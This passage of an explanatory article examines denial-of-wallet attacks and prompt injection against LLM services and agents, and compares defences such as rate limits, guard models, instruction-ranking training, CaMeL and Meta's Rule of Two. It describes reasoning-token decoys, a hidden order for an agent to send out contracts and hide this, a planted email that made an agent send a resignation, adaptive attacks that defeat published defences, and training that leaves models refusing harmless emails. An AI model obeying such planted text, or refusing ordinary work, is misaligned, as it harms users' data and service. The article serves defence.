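with the decoy: 60 × 10,624 = 637,440 tokens a minute.

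At $10 per million tokens, the first case costs about $14 an hour and the second about $382, even though both count the same toward a limit on requests.

Providers therefore limit tokens too. On its lowest standard tier, Anthropic allows 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens per minute for Claude Opus 5.5. A customer would reach the output limit after about 1,040 requests if answers averaged 384 tokens, or about 37 if they averaged 10,624. In both cases, the customer would reach the output limit before the request limit.

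Output is hard to limit because nobody knows how long an answer will be when the request arrives. OpenAI counts the output in advance as the larger of two numbers, the maximum answer length the customer has set and an estimate based on the length of the request. A customer who allows 16,000 tokens and gets an answer of 384 has still used up 16,000 of the allowance, so OpenAI advises setting the maximum close to the expected length. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them, so setting a high maximum doesn't use up any of the customer's allowance. But the limit can take effect only after the model has done the work, so if a hundred requests start together and all turn out to be long, the server has already accepted them.

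Neither method distinguishes an attack from heavy use, and both can penalise the wrong people when an attack uses planted text. If a shop's chatbot keeps retrieving a page that contains a decoy, customers' ordinary questions use up the shop's token allowance. The limit keeps the bill down, but customers who asked about something else then get errors.

### Caps on answers and time

An operator can also cap the length of each answer, including its reasoning. A cap of 2,000 tokens would cut the cost of the reasoning on the Mars question by about four fifths when the decoy is present. But the model might reach the cap while still working on the puzzle, so the user would get no answer to a question that normally needs 384 tokens. It would also cut off the reasoning on hard mathematics problems, where users have good reason to want long reasoning.

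Li and colleagues tested output caps against ThinkTrap on a small model running on four older graphics cards. They sent 10 hostile prompts a minute, a rate they say commercial services commonly allow. Each took about four minutes to process, so around 40 were soon running at once. After about 80 prompts, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed.

A cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. With a cap of 256, the server still slowed considerably, and only a cap of 128 kept it stable. Li and colleagues conclude that caps low enough to work would ruin the service, since 128 tokens is about a paragraph.

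That conclusion probably doesn't apply to better-equipped services. Ten 256-token answers a minute come to only about 43 tokens a second, and ten honest users with ordinary questions would need as much. A server that can't handle that load is too weak for its job even without an attack. The researchers also ran the model with a general-purpose library, Transformers, instead of a dedicated serving program such as vLLM, which manages memory and batches much more efficiently. Caps did more in the study by Wang and colleagues, where an attack that fills a server's memory had hardly any effect on a model with a short context limit.

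OWASP also recommends timeouts, which end a request after a fixed time. A timeout is easy to add, but it can hurt honest users most during an attack. At the speeds Wang and colleagues measured for one model, a 500-token answer would take about 18 seconds normally and 97 under attack, so a 60-second timeout would cut it off only during an attack. The timeout also has to stop the model. If it only closes the user's connection, the server may keep generating an answer that nobody will read, and the user will probably ask again.

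For agents, the equivalent is a limit on steps, which OWASP recommends as one way to restrict the total number of actions. Stopping an agent after 10 steps instead of 20 can save well over half the input tokens, but it can also leave a long, legitimate job unfinished.

### Spending caps

A spending cap limits the total loss, whatever caused it. Anthropic caps each organisation's monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on its tier, and lets customers set a lower limit. Customers on custom contracts have no standard cap.

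The protection a spending cap gives depends mostly on how close it is to the customer's normal bill. At hypothetical prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a thief using Claude Opus 5.5 at the lowest tier's full rate would spend $8 a minute and reach the $500 cap in about an hour. On the tier with a $200,000 cap, the thief could spend $40 a minute for three and a half days. A company on that tier that normally spends $3,000 a month would be unwise to rely on the standard cap.

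A $500 cap that took effect immediately would have prevented more than 99% of the $82,314 in charges billed to the three developers in Mexico.

OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* warns that changes to enforced spending limits can take time to apply. A cap can also fail because billing data arrives late. If it relied on data 10 hours old, like the Brazilian family's, it would not stop a theft that is over in 40 minutes.

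A cap also turns a denial-of-wallet attack into an outage. When an organisation reaches Anthropic's cap, the service stops until the first day of the next month unless the organisation gets a higher limit. An attacker who used up the budget on the 2nd could leave a small business without its chatbot for four weeks. An outage is still better than bankruptcy, and the business can choose to pay more to restore the service, which it couldn't do if the money were already gone. For a hospital or an emergency line, though, alerting a person may be safer than stopping the service automatically.

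### Sharing a server by tokens served

Once the server accepts a request, a scheduler decides when the model works on it. If the scheduler follows the order of arrival, a customer who sends 100 requests gets 100 places in the queue.

The Virtual Token Counter, a scheduling policy from 2024, shares out the work by customer instead. The server keeps a count for each customer and updates it as the model works:

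new count = old count + (input weight × input tokens) + (output weight × output tokens).

The next free place goes to the waiting customer with the lowest weighted token count. Output usually has the higher weight because it takes more work. With weights of 1 for input and 2 for output, an ordinary request with 500 tokens each of input and output adds 1,500 to a customer's count, while a ThinkTrap prompt with 20 tokens of input and 4,096 of output adds 8,212. The ordinary customer would get more than five turns for each one the attacker got. The attacker can send as many requests as before, but they mostly wait behind one another.

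Li and colleagues tested a defence based on this policy, but theirs limits each request instead of each customer. The server generates up to a fixed number of tokens for a request, for example 1,024. If the answer is unfinished, the server pauses the request, saves its progress and sends it to the back of the queue. With that limit, a 200-token answer finishes in its first turn, while a 10,000-token answer needs ten turns.

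They ran a model with 70 billion parameters on eight Ascend 910B processors and again sent 10 hostile prompts a minute. The service stayed available with this scheduling, but the scheduler kept interrupting legitimate requests that needed long answers, such as mathematics problems and plans for robots. The defence was also weaker when several attackers sent long requests at once, because the queue of unfinished requests grew and new users had to wait behind it.

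The paper is inconsistent about how the server handles long requests. It first describes the server as pausing a long request and resuming it later, but in the discussion of the results, the server ends the request at the limit. This matters because a scheduler that ends long requests is just an output cap.

Li and colleagues also tried a detector that stopped any answer that repeated four-token sequences too often. The service still collapsed after only a few dozen hostile prompts. ThinkTrap makes a model go over the same ideas in varying words, so the sequences don't recur often enough to trigger the detector. The detector also slowed the service from the start, since it had to inspect every answer.

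Wang and colleagues discuss several changes to how a server manages memory, but tested none of them. The scheduler could let a small request overtake a large one that doesn't fit in memory. This would remove most of the blocking in their attack, but an attacker could then fill the gaps with small requests. When memory runs out, the server could interrupt the request using the most memory instead of the newest one. This would interrupt the attacker more often, but also anyone working on a long document. Wang and colleagues think a low enough quota on each customer's memory would keep a single customer from filling the server.

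### Schedulers that predict the length of an answer

Serving short requests first reduces the average wait. Suppose a server handles one request at a time, and a 60-second request arrives just ahead of three that take 2 seconds each. Served in order of arrival, the four requests finish after 60, 62, 64 and 66 seconds, an average of 63. With the short ones first, they finish after 2, 4, 6 and 66 seconds, an average of 19.5, and the long request finishes only 6 seconds later than it would have otherwise.

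The length of a language model's answer isn't known in advance, so some schedulers predict it from the prompt in order to run short requests first. Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026) showed in *Jumping the Line* that users can exploit this to influence their place in the queue. Text they added to requests made a scheduler called TRAIL predict a much shorter answer than the model went on to write.

The added text reduced predicted lengths by up to 83.4%. The researchers then measured the effect on a real server running Llama-3-8B on one graphics card, with 20 ordinary requests and five altered ones in each of five workloads. The altered requests finished up to 1.53 times as fast on average. Part of that gain came from shorter answers, and the rest came from moving ahead of other users' requests in the queue.

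An attacker who gained this advantage would also get worse answers. On one set of everyday instructions, an automated judge preferred Llama-3-8B's answers to the reference answers in 84% of cases before the change and 23% after it. A customer who wants good answers therefore has little to gain, but the drop in quality doesn't matter to someone who only wants to delay others.

Dai and colleagues had full access to the model and the predictor while they prepared the text, which a customer of a commercial service wouldn't have. But text prepared on Llama-3-8B still reduced another model's predictions by an average of 58.8%, and text prepared on that model reduced Llama-3-8B's predictions by 25.2%.

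They tested two remedies. A prediction floor sets a minimum predicted length for every answer, so with a floor of 80 tokens, a prediction of 5 counts as 80. Coarse grouping rounds predictions up to the end of a wide interval, so with intervals of 128 tokens, predictions of 10 and 120 both count as 128. With either remedy, lowering a prediction often gains the attacker nothing.

| Scheduler | Speed-up of altered requests | Slowdown of other requests (95th percentile) | Other requests slowed |
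|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy (floor tests) | 1.43× | 1.35× | 37.0% |
| Floor of 80 tokens | 1.36× | 1.26× | 27.0% |
| Floor of 120 tokens | 1.20× | 1.22× | 59.0% |
| No remedy (grouping tests) | 1.42× | 1.43× | 55.3% |
| Groups of 32 tokens | 1.42× | 1.38× | 50.7% |
| Groups of 64 tokens | 1.35× | 1.21× | 40.3% |
| Groups of 128 tokens | 1.25× | 1.13× | 44.0% |

The higher floor and the widest groups each reduced the attacker's advantage by roughly half. The higher floor shortened the worst delays but made more of the other requests late. The widest groups look better on these figures because they reduced both the length of the delays and the number of people affected.

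The experiment was too small to settle the choice between the two remedies. The two rows without a remedy describe the same setup, yet 37% of other requests slowed down in one and 55% in the other. Both remedies also remove some of the benefit of predicting lengths. If the groups were wide enough to hold every answer, the scheduler would handle requests in order of arrival. A provider could also give requests credit for the time they have already waited, so that none could be overtaken forever. Dai and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

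### Monitoring each user's pattern

Operators can also watch for unusual use and restrict only the accounts that show it. OpenAI advises its customers to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each of their own users, and to block or manually review anyone who exceeds it. Manual review is slow, but it lets the reviewer ask a heavy user why they need so much.

Wang and colleagues propose tracking each user's ratio of output to input tokens. If a user's requests keep producing answers of the maximum length, the operator would temporarily isolate that user or lower their rate limit. This method needs only two numbers that the operator already records for billing, and it does not require judging the wording of prompts. That is an advantage because the prompts in their own attack read like ordinary English, so a filter that looks for gibberish would miss them.

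The paper includes no test of the proposal, and the ratio of output tokens to input tokens would be a poor way to identify attacks on its own. The paper's plain-language prompts had an average ratio of 11.8, but a student who asks for a 1,000-word essay in 20 words gets a ratio of about 50. The operator would have to look for a pattern over many requests. An attacker could also lower the ratio by adding pages of useless text, although that text would cost money too.

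Planted decoys are even harder to find from the ratio of output to input tokens, because the retrieved page counts as input. If a service reads 7,000 tokens of an article and then generates 10,624, the ratio is only about 1.5. The same question without the decoy would have a ratio of about 0.05, but almost any request to write something has a ratio higher than 1.5.

### Many accounts, stolen keys and planted text

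Per-account limits are weaker against an attacker with many accounts. A hundred accounts limited to 10 requests a minute each can together send 1,000 a minute, and a scheduler that shares work equally among customers gives them a hundred shares. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack could use several identities to get round per-account limits, but not limits on a whole company, a payment method or the entire service. Linking accounts by payment method is probably the most useful of these, since payment details are harder to invent than email addresses, but it doesn't help a free service. Limits on the entire service make honest users compete with the attacker for the remaining capacity.

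By contrast, a thief with a stolen key has the advantage of a single account with a good history. The account has passed the provider's checks and may have had its limits raised over the years, so the best sign of theft is a departure from the owner's habits. The Mexican company normally spent about $6 a day, while charges on the stolen key averaged about $29 a minute over two days. With live figures, an alert set at ten times normal daily spending would have gone off after about two minutes, but with a 10-hour delay, about $17,000 would already have been spent.

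Text planted in a page gets past most of these defences because the requests come from real customers, in normal numbers, with questions of normal length. Output caps and spending caps still limit the loss, but only by cutting off those customers. An operator that records tokens by retrieved page as well as by user can find the page responsible and remove it from the collection without changing anyone's limits. This works only for pages that the service retrieves often enough to show a pattern, but the others cost little.

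## Filters, training and restricted permissions

Rate limits and spending caps contain the cost of an attack, but they don't stop a single email from diverting an agent. Suppose a sales manager asks her AI agent to summarise an email from a supplier. The agent can search her mailbox and send mail in her name. Someone has hidden an instruction in white text below the signature to send the company's latest contracts to an outside address and leave this out of the summary.

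A filter could remove the order before the model reads it, and training could make the model less likely to follow it. The agent's designers could also restrict its permissions so that it can't send the contracts even if the model follows the order.

### Filtering the text

The simplest filter discards text that a person wouldn't see, such as white letters on a white background. It would remove the order from the manager's email and most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. An attacker can get past this filter by writing the order in visible text. The manager might notice it if she read the email, but she asked for a summary to avoid doing so.

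Another kind of filter looks for improbable text. Automated searches for attacks often produce jumbles of unrelated words and characters, which rarely occur in normal writing. The filter measures this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability that a language model gives to each token, based on the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If every token has a probability of 1 in 5,000, it is 5,000. The filter blocks anything above a chosen threshold.

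In *SHIELD*, Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2026) tested a perplexity filter on four kinds of resource-exhaustion prompts. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught and the share of alarms that were correct into a score out of 100. The filter scored between 96 and 99 on the three kinds that were at least partly gibberish, but only 37 on the fourth, which was written in fluent language. The order in the manager's email is an ordinary sentence, so this filter would let it through.

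Blocking particular phrases is no more reliable. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against this approach in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* because an attacker can rephrase an order in endless ways.

Guard models can recognise some malicious instructions that aren't on any fixed list, because developers usually train these classifiers on both ordinary text and known attacks. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes running such classifiers on emails and files before Gemini answers. The software leaves out any material in which the classifiers find malicious instructions, and blocks the answer if they find them in all of it. The manager asked about only one email, so correctly flagging it would protect her contracts but leave her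 without a summary.

Guard models are best at catching attacks that resemble their training data. They may miss an instruction disguised as routine office procedure. None of the three guard products tested against OverThink flagged its general-purpose decoy.

Google also filters Gemini's output by not displaying images from external URLs and by removing suspicious links. Google says the image method used in EchoLeak doesn't work on Gemini as a result. In the manager's case, these filters would stop the agent from leaking a contract through an image, but not from attaching the contract to an email.

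### False alarms and overloaded guards

Attacks are rare, so even an accurate filter can raise many more false alarms than correct ones. Imagine a company that receives a million emails, of which 100 contain a planted order. A filter that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless emails would raise

correct alarms: 100 × 90% = 90

false alarms: 999,900 × 1% = 9,999.

The filter would block about 111 harmless employee emails for every attack it stopped. The company could raise the filter's threshold, but the filter would then miss more attacks.

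Attackers can also target the filter itself. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed that an attacker can trigger false alarms in a guard model so that it blocks legitimate users. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, showed that planted text can overload a guard model and delay the agents that depend on it.

SHIELD, Sivaroopan and colleagues' defense against resource-exhaustion prompts, runs its checker as a separate model with a tight limit on output length. The checker only has to classify the request, so a low limit does much less harm than it would to a model that writes answers for users. If the checker reaches its limit, the system can treat the request as suspicious and save it for human review.

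Limiting the checker's computation reduces how much an attacker can waste, but someone still has to decide what happens to a request when the checker reaches its limit without a verdict. If the system lets the request through, an attacker can get past the checker by making it reach the limit. If the system blocks the request, a legitimate user with an unusually complicated request may get no answer.

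SHIELD is designed to avoid using the checker for familiar attacks. It first compares a request with a collection of known attack prompts, which takes 97 milliseconds, and then searches the request for known attack fragments, which takes 63 milliseconds. Only requests that pass both tests go to the checker, which takes about 1,600 milliseconds. When an attack gets through, another part of the system tests pieces of it on an isolated copy of the model, finds the harmful part and adds it to the collection.

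Sivaroopan and colleagues stress the time saved when the quick tests catch an attack. But an honest request must pass all three tests before the main model starts. If the tests run one after another, every honest user waits about 1.8 seconds longer for an answer.

In their tests, SHIELD scored between 95 and 100 on all four kinds of attack. It did far better than the perplexity filter on fluent prompts, but no better on one of the partly fluent kinds (95.3 against 95.8). They chose the setting for the first comparison so that it raised no false alarms in a validation set of 100 prompts. That is a small sample for a busy service, because a filter that wrongly flags 3% of legitimate requests would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 100 of them.

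### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers also train models to prioritise instructions by their source. The operator's instructions come first, then the user's, and the model should normally ignore orders in retrieved text. In the manager's case, a model trained this way should summarise the supplier's email and leave the contracts alone.

The training examples pair an ordinary task with retrieved text that contains a planted order. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods. With StruQ, a developer records what the model does with a clean email and trains it to do the same when the email contains an order. SecAlign instead uses pairs of responses, one that serves the user and one that follows the planted order, and trains the model to prefer the first.

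With reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself and gets a score:

reward = (1 if it completes the user's task, otherwise 0) × (0 if it carries out the planted order, otherwise 1).

The model earns a reward only if it finishes the user's task without obeying the attacker. Finishing the task matters because a model that refused to read the supplier's email would protect the contracts but be useless to the manager. The score is crude, though, because a model that ignores the attacker's order but stops before finishing the summary gets zero, just like one that sends the contracts.

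Companies look for new attacks to use in this training. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, then generates variants of them. It trains its defences on some of the variants and tests them on others. Gavish says training has significantly reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini without making the model less efficient, but gives no figures.

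OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that searches for weaknesses in the Atlas browser's agent. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the attacker planted an email in a test user's inbox. The agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply but sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks.

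### Marking the untrusted text

Operators who can't retrain a model can mark where retrieved text begins and ends in its context. With a method called Spotlighting, they put markers around part of the text and tell the model which part to trust. With Prompt Sandwiching, they repeat the user's request after the retrieved material, so the manager's request for a summary would appear before and after the email. Google surrounds retrieved material with reminders to do the user's task and ignore any orders in the text.

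Marking untrusted text takes little effort, and David C lists it among the measures that can make an attack harder. But the markers are just tokens in the same context as the planted instruction, so the model can still follow that instruction.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of attacks, many of them older than the defence. A low attack success rate shows that the defence stops those attacks, but a determined attacker will change the wording until something works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues therefore retested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one.

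Researchers tested defences with automated attacks that repeatedly proposed a text, measured how close it came to succeeding and used the result to write the next one. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the rates reported in most of the defences' original tests were near zero.

These are the results of the automated search against eight defences, with the success rate in simulated tasks:

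| Defence | Method | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off the trusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer responses that serve the user | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Guard models | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Guard model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

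On a fixed set of attacks, the attack success rate had been as low as 1% for the two marking methods and 2% for Meta-SecAlign. The other four defences, including StruQ, also failed. Two of them were meant to stop jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks got past both at least 98% of the time.

MELON runs the agent normally, then again with a harmless request to summarise the retrieved material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the material and not from the user. The researchers' automated search defeated this check by finding instructions that took effect only during the normal run, so the two runs no longer matched.

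Training failed in a similar way. Most of the successful attacks on the trained models used text disguised as instructions from the operator. Training a model to prioritize the operator's instructions doesn't help if an attacker can make an email look like them.

The guard models missed orders that looked like ordinary business rules. An attacker could disguise the order to the manager's agent as a records policy that requires it to copy contracts to an archive address whenever it summarises a supplier's email. A filter strict enough to catch this would also block many real messages about company policy.

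These percentages don't predict how often an ordinary scam email would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and their tests of guard models let the attacker see the guard's confidence score after each attempt. A criminal who writes to the manager probably can't see that score, though someone with access to the same product could practise on it. The researchers also tested each defence separately, while companies usually combine several. They concede that guard models are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

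On a selection of defences and tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded every time. Hundreds of people making many attempts have an advantage over one attacker, but a popular product will also attract hundreds of attackers.

### When more examples don't help

If a model fails against new attacks, its developer could use a program to find thousands more and train the model on those. But a November 2026 paper by He and colleagues reported that training on a larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker defence than training on a smaller one.

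The researchers ran two attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 simulated tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks, yielding 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33%, yielding 4,282. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on the two collections of attacks, then tested them on 40 other tasks with three kinds of attack absent from training. They repeated the experiment with another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, for which the two collections were nearly equal in size (1,783 and 1,671).

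The table gives the worst result across the three kinds of attack and the number of ordinary tasks each model could still complete without an attack. "Copying" means training the model to repeat what it did with clean material.

| Model and training | Hijacked, smaller collection (of 40) | Hijacked, larger collection (of 40) | Ordinary tasks completed, smaller (of 97) | Ordinary tasks completed, larger (of 97) |
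|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 53 | 59 |
| Qwen, copying | 6 | 5 | 48 | 52 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 29 | 25 |
| Llama, copying | 6 | 8 | 15 | 16 |

Training on the larger collection produced a weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. Only the result for Qwen with reinforcement learning suggests a substantial effect, and that agent also completed more ordinary tasks than the one trained on the smaller collection. The experiment is good evidence that collecting more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that it usually makes the defence worse.

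Training on either collection probably made the models harder to hijack than no training at all. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen model.

The harm to ordinary work is clearer. Llama completed 39 of the 97 ordinary tasks before training by copying, and only 15 or 16 afterwards. He and colleagues think such training may teach a model to refuse or stop whenever harmless text contains something that looks like an order. Such a model might refuse to summarise a supplier's email that asks for payment by Friday.

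The researchers think the defence is weaker because the attack programs repeat themselves. Once a program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn more reward by using the trick on other tasks. Both programs include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on differences in wording, so a program can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

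He and colleagues' own system, PIPETTE, rewards variety in the method of attack. A language model describes how each successful attack diverted the agent, and the system groups these descriptions into a list of techniques. The attack program then gets an extra reward of

(1 if the attack succeeds, otherwise 0) × (1 − how well the known techniques explain it).

A new trick that works earns a reward close to 1, while a reworded old trick earns almost nothing. The system updates the list during training, so a new trick soon stops earning the extra reward. PIPETTE also trains the agent to consider whether an action serves the user's request before taking it.

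After this training, attackers who revised their text about 250 times per task succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. Qwen completed 63 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 60 before training. These results are much better than those in the table, but the researchers were testing their own defence. The results of Nasr and colleagues are a good reason to wait for someone else to try to break it before relying on it.

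### Separating planning from reading

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers and others published in 2025, restricts what planted text can change. It divides the work between two models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program that lists the steps. The reading model processes untrusted material but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and passes the reading model's results from one step to the next.

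For the manager's request, the program would fetch the supplier's email, have the reading model summarise it and display the result. The planning model writes this program without reading the email, so the planted order can't add a step that sends contracts. The reading model might still follow the order, but it has no access to the mailbox.

The attacker can still change the summary. For example, the email could make the reading model leave out a price increase, and the manager would have no reason to suspect it. CaMeL prevents unauthorised actions but doesn't check whether the text it returns is true.

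Separating the two models doesn't always prevent harmful actions. Suppose the manager asks the agent to find Bob's address in a group chat and send him a meeting time. The program needs a step that sends a message, but someone could plant a false address in the chat. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. Before any tool runs, CaMeL checks the labels against the operator's rules, which might forbid sending messages to an address from an untrusted source.

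That rule would also block Bob's real address if it came from the same chat, because the label records where the address came from, not whether it is correct. The agent would have to ask the manager or look Bob up in a trusted address book. Someone also has to write the rules, and a missing or careless rule can let an attack through.

CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, which can waste work. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. The agent could spend a long time analysing an alert before CaMeL blocks the disconnection because the program has no approval step. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it runs and sends any fault back to the planning model for repair. This requires simplifying loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe program.

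*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares the design with a sandbox, which limits the systems a program can reach. An agent in a sandbox that allows email can still send out confidential data in a plausible message, while CaMeL can take into account where the data came from. Companies can use CaMeL without retraining a model. But the planning model writes its programs in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that some features of the language make it hard to guarantee in advance where data will go.

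### Limiting what an agent may combine

A simpler approach is to avoid giving one agent every permission that an attack needs. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- the agent processes untrusted input
- the agent has access to private data or sensitive systems
- the agent can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The manager's agent has all three. Its operator could let it read only emails from trusted senders, but a supplier is probably a trusted sender, and a criminal may have taken over the supplier's account. The operator could also cut off its access to private data, but an email assistant that can't access the mailbox is of little use. The best choice is to let it send mail only to approved recipients or after the manager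 has checked the message. She would lose nothing in this case, because the agent doesn't need to send anything to produce a summary.

An operator has to find every way an agent can communicate. EchoLeak showed that even when an assistant only displays answers, loading an image could send data out.

Meta also allows an agent to change its permissions during a session. An agent could search the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files. That ability must not be restored during the session, because the agent's context may still contain a malicious instruction from the web, which could lead it to send out the files' contents.

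The rule targets the most serious attacks, such as theft of private data. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answer, so the manager could still get a false summary. Meta also concedes that some useful agents don't fit the rule, such as those that work in the background when nobody is available to approve their actions.

David C recommends a related principle, which he credits to a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. The supplier isn't allowed to search the manager's mailbox, so the agent shouldn't be able to either while it processes the supplier's email.

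### Asking a person first

Many agents ask for confirmation before taking a consequential action. Google's assistant, for example, shows the user which calendar events it is about to delete and waits for approval. If the manager's agent tried to send the contracts, she would get a request to approve an email she never asked for. The same check would probably have prevented the resignation in OpenAI's test.

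The check works only if the person reads the request and can see what will happen. The manager would learn nothing about the contracts from a message that said only "Allow the agent to finish this task?" Ordinary software should display the actual recipient and attachments, because a diverted model could write a false description.

Frequent requests for approval also make people careless. If the agent asked the manager to approve 50 actions a day, nearly all of them harmless, she might soon approve them without reading. Meta mentions this risk. An operator can reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only for actions that move money, delete data or send information to someone new. A summary that stays on the manager's screen wouldn't need approval.

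### Solving the problem or containing it

Security specialists disagree about whether developers can solve prompt injection inside the model or should assume that some attacks will always succeed and limit the damage. David C takes the second view, arguing that prompt injection may never be fully preventable because language models don't separate instructions from data. He advises developers to rely mainly on safeguards that don't depend on the model's behaviour, and not to use a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk.

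Meta calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs", but it presents the Rule of Two as necessary only until models can reliably detect and refuse such attacks.

OpenAI and Google put more effort into improving their models but don't promise a complete solution either. OpenAI said that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Gavish (2026) wrote that it is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Both companies sell agents, so they have no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

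OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. This weakens the case for filters that look for suspicious strings. It also suggests that training has limits, since experienced employees still fall for well-written fraud.

Anthropic's models have had the same weakness. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most powerful model, fell for targeted attacks in more than three of ten attempts. Anthropic has released several models since, so the figure is out of date. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a researcher at Anthropic and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue that a test can show a defence is broken but can never prove it robust, though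 they aren't stating company policy.

Much of the disagreement depends on how low the failure rate must be. Suppose training reduced the chance that a model follows a planted instruction to 1 in 1,000. A single user might never see a failure, but a criminal whose email reached 100,000 agents would still succeed about 100 times. If the agents couldn't send mail without approval, each of those 100 attacks would also require a person to approve a message they hadn't asked for.

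Companies therefore combine defences. If a filter misses 20% of planted orders, the model follows 5% of those, and users approve 10% of the resulting actions, the attacker succeeds with

20% × 5% × 10% = 0.1%

of the orders. But a well-written order may do better at every stage. If an order that looks like a normal company procedure gets past the filter 90% of the time, the model half the time and the user half the time, it succeeds in 22.5% of cases. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of guard models too. A rule that blocks all mail to unapproved addresses would stop both kinds of order, provided the software enforces it correctly.

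Containment is therefore most useful when an attack needs the agent to do something, such as send the contracts, and much less useful when the harm comes from the answer itself. If the summary left out the price increase, the manager could sign a bad contract even if the agent was barred from sending mail. To prevent that, either the model has to summarise the email accurately despite the planted text, or she has to read the email herself.
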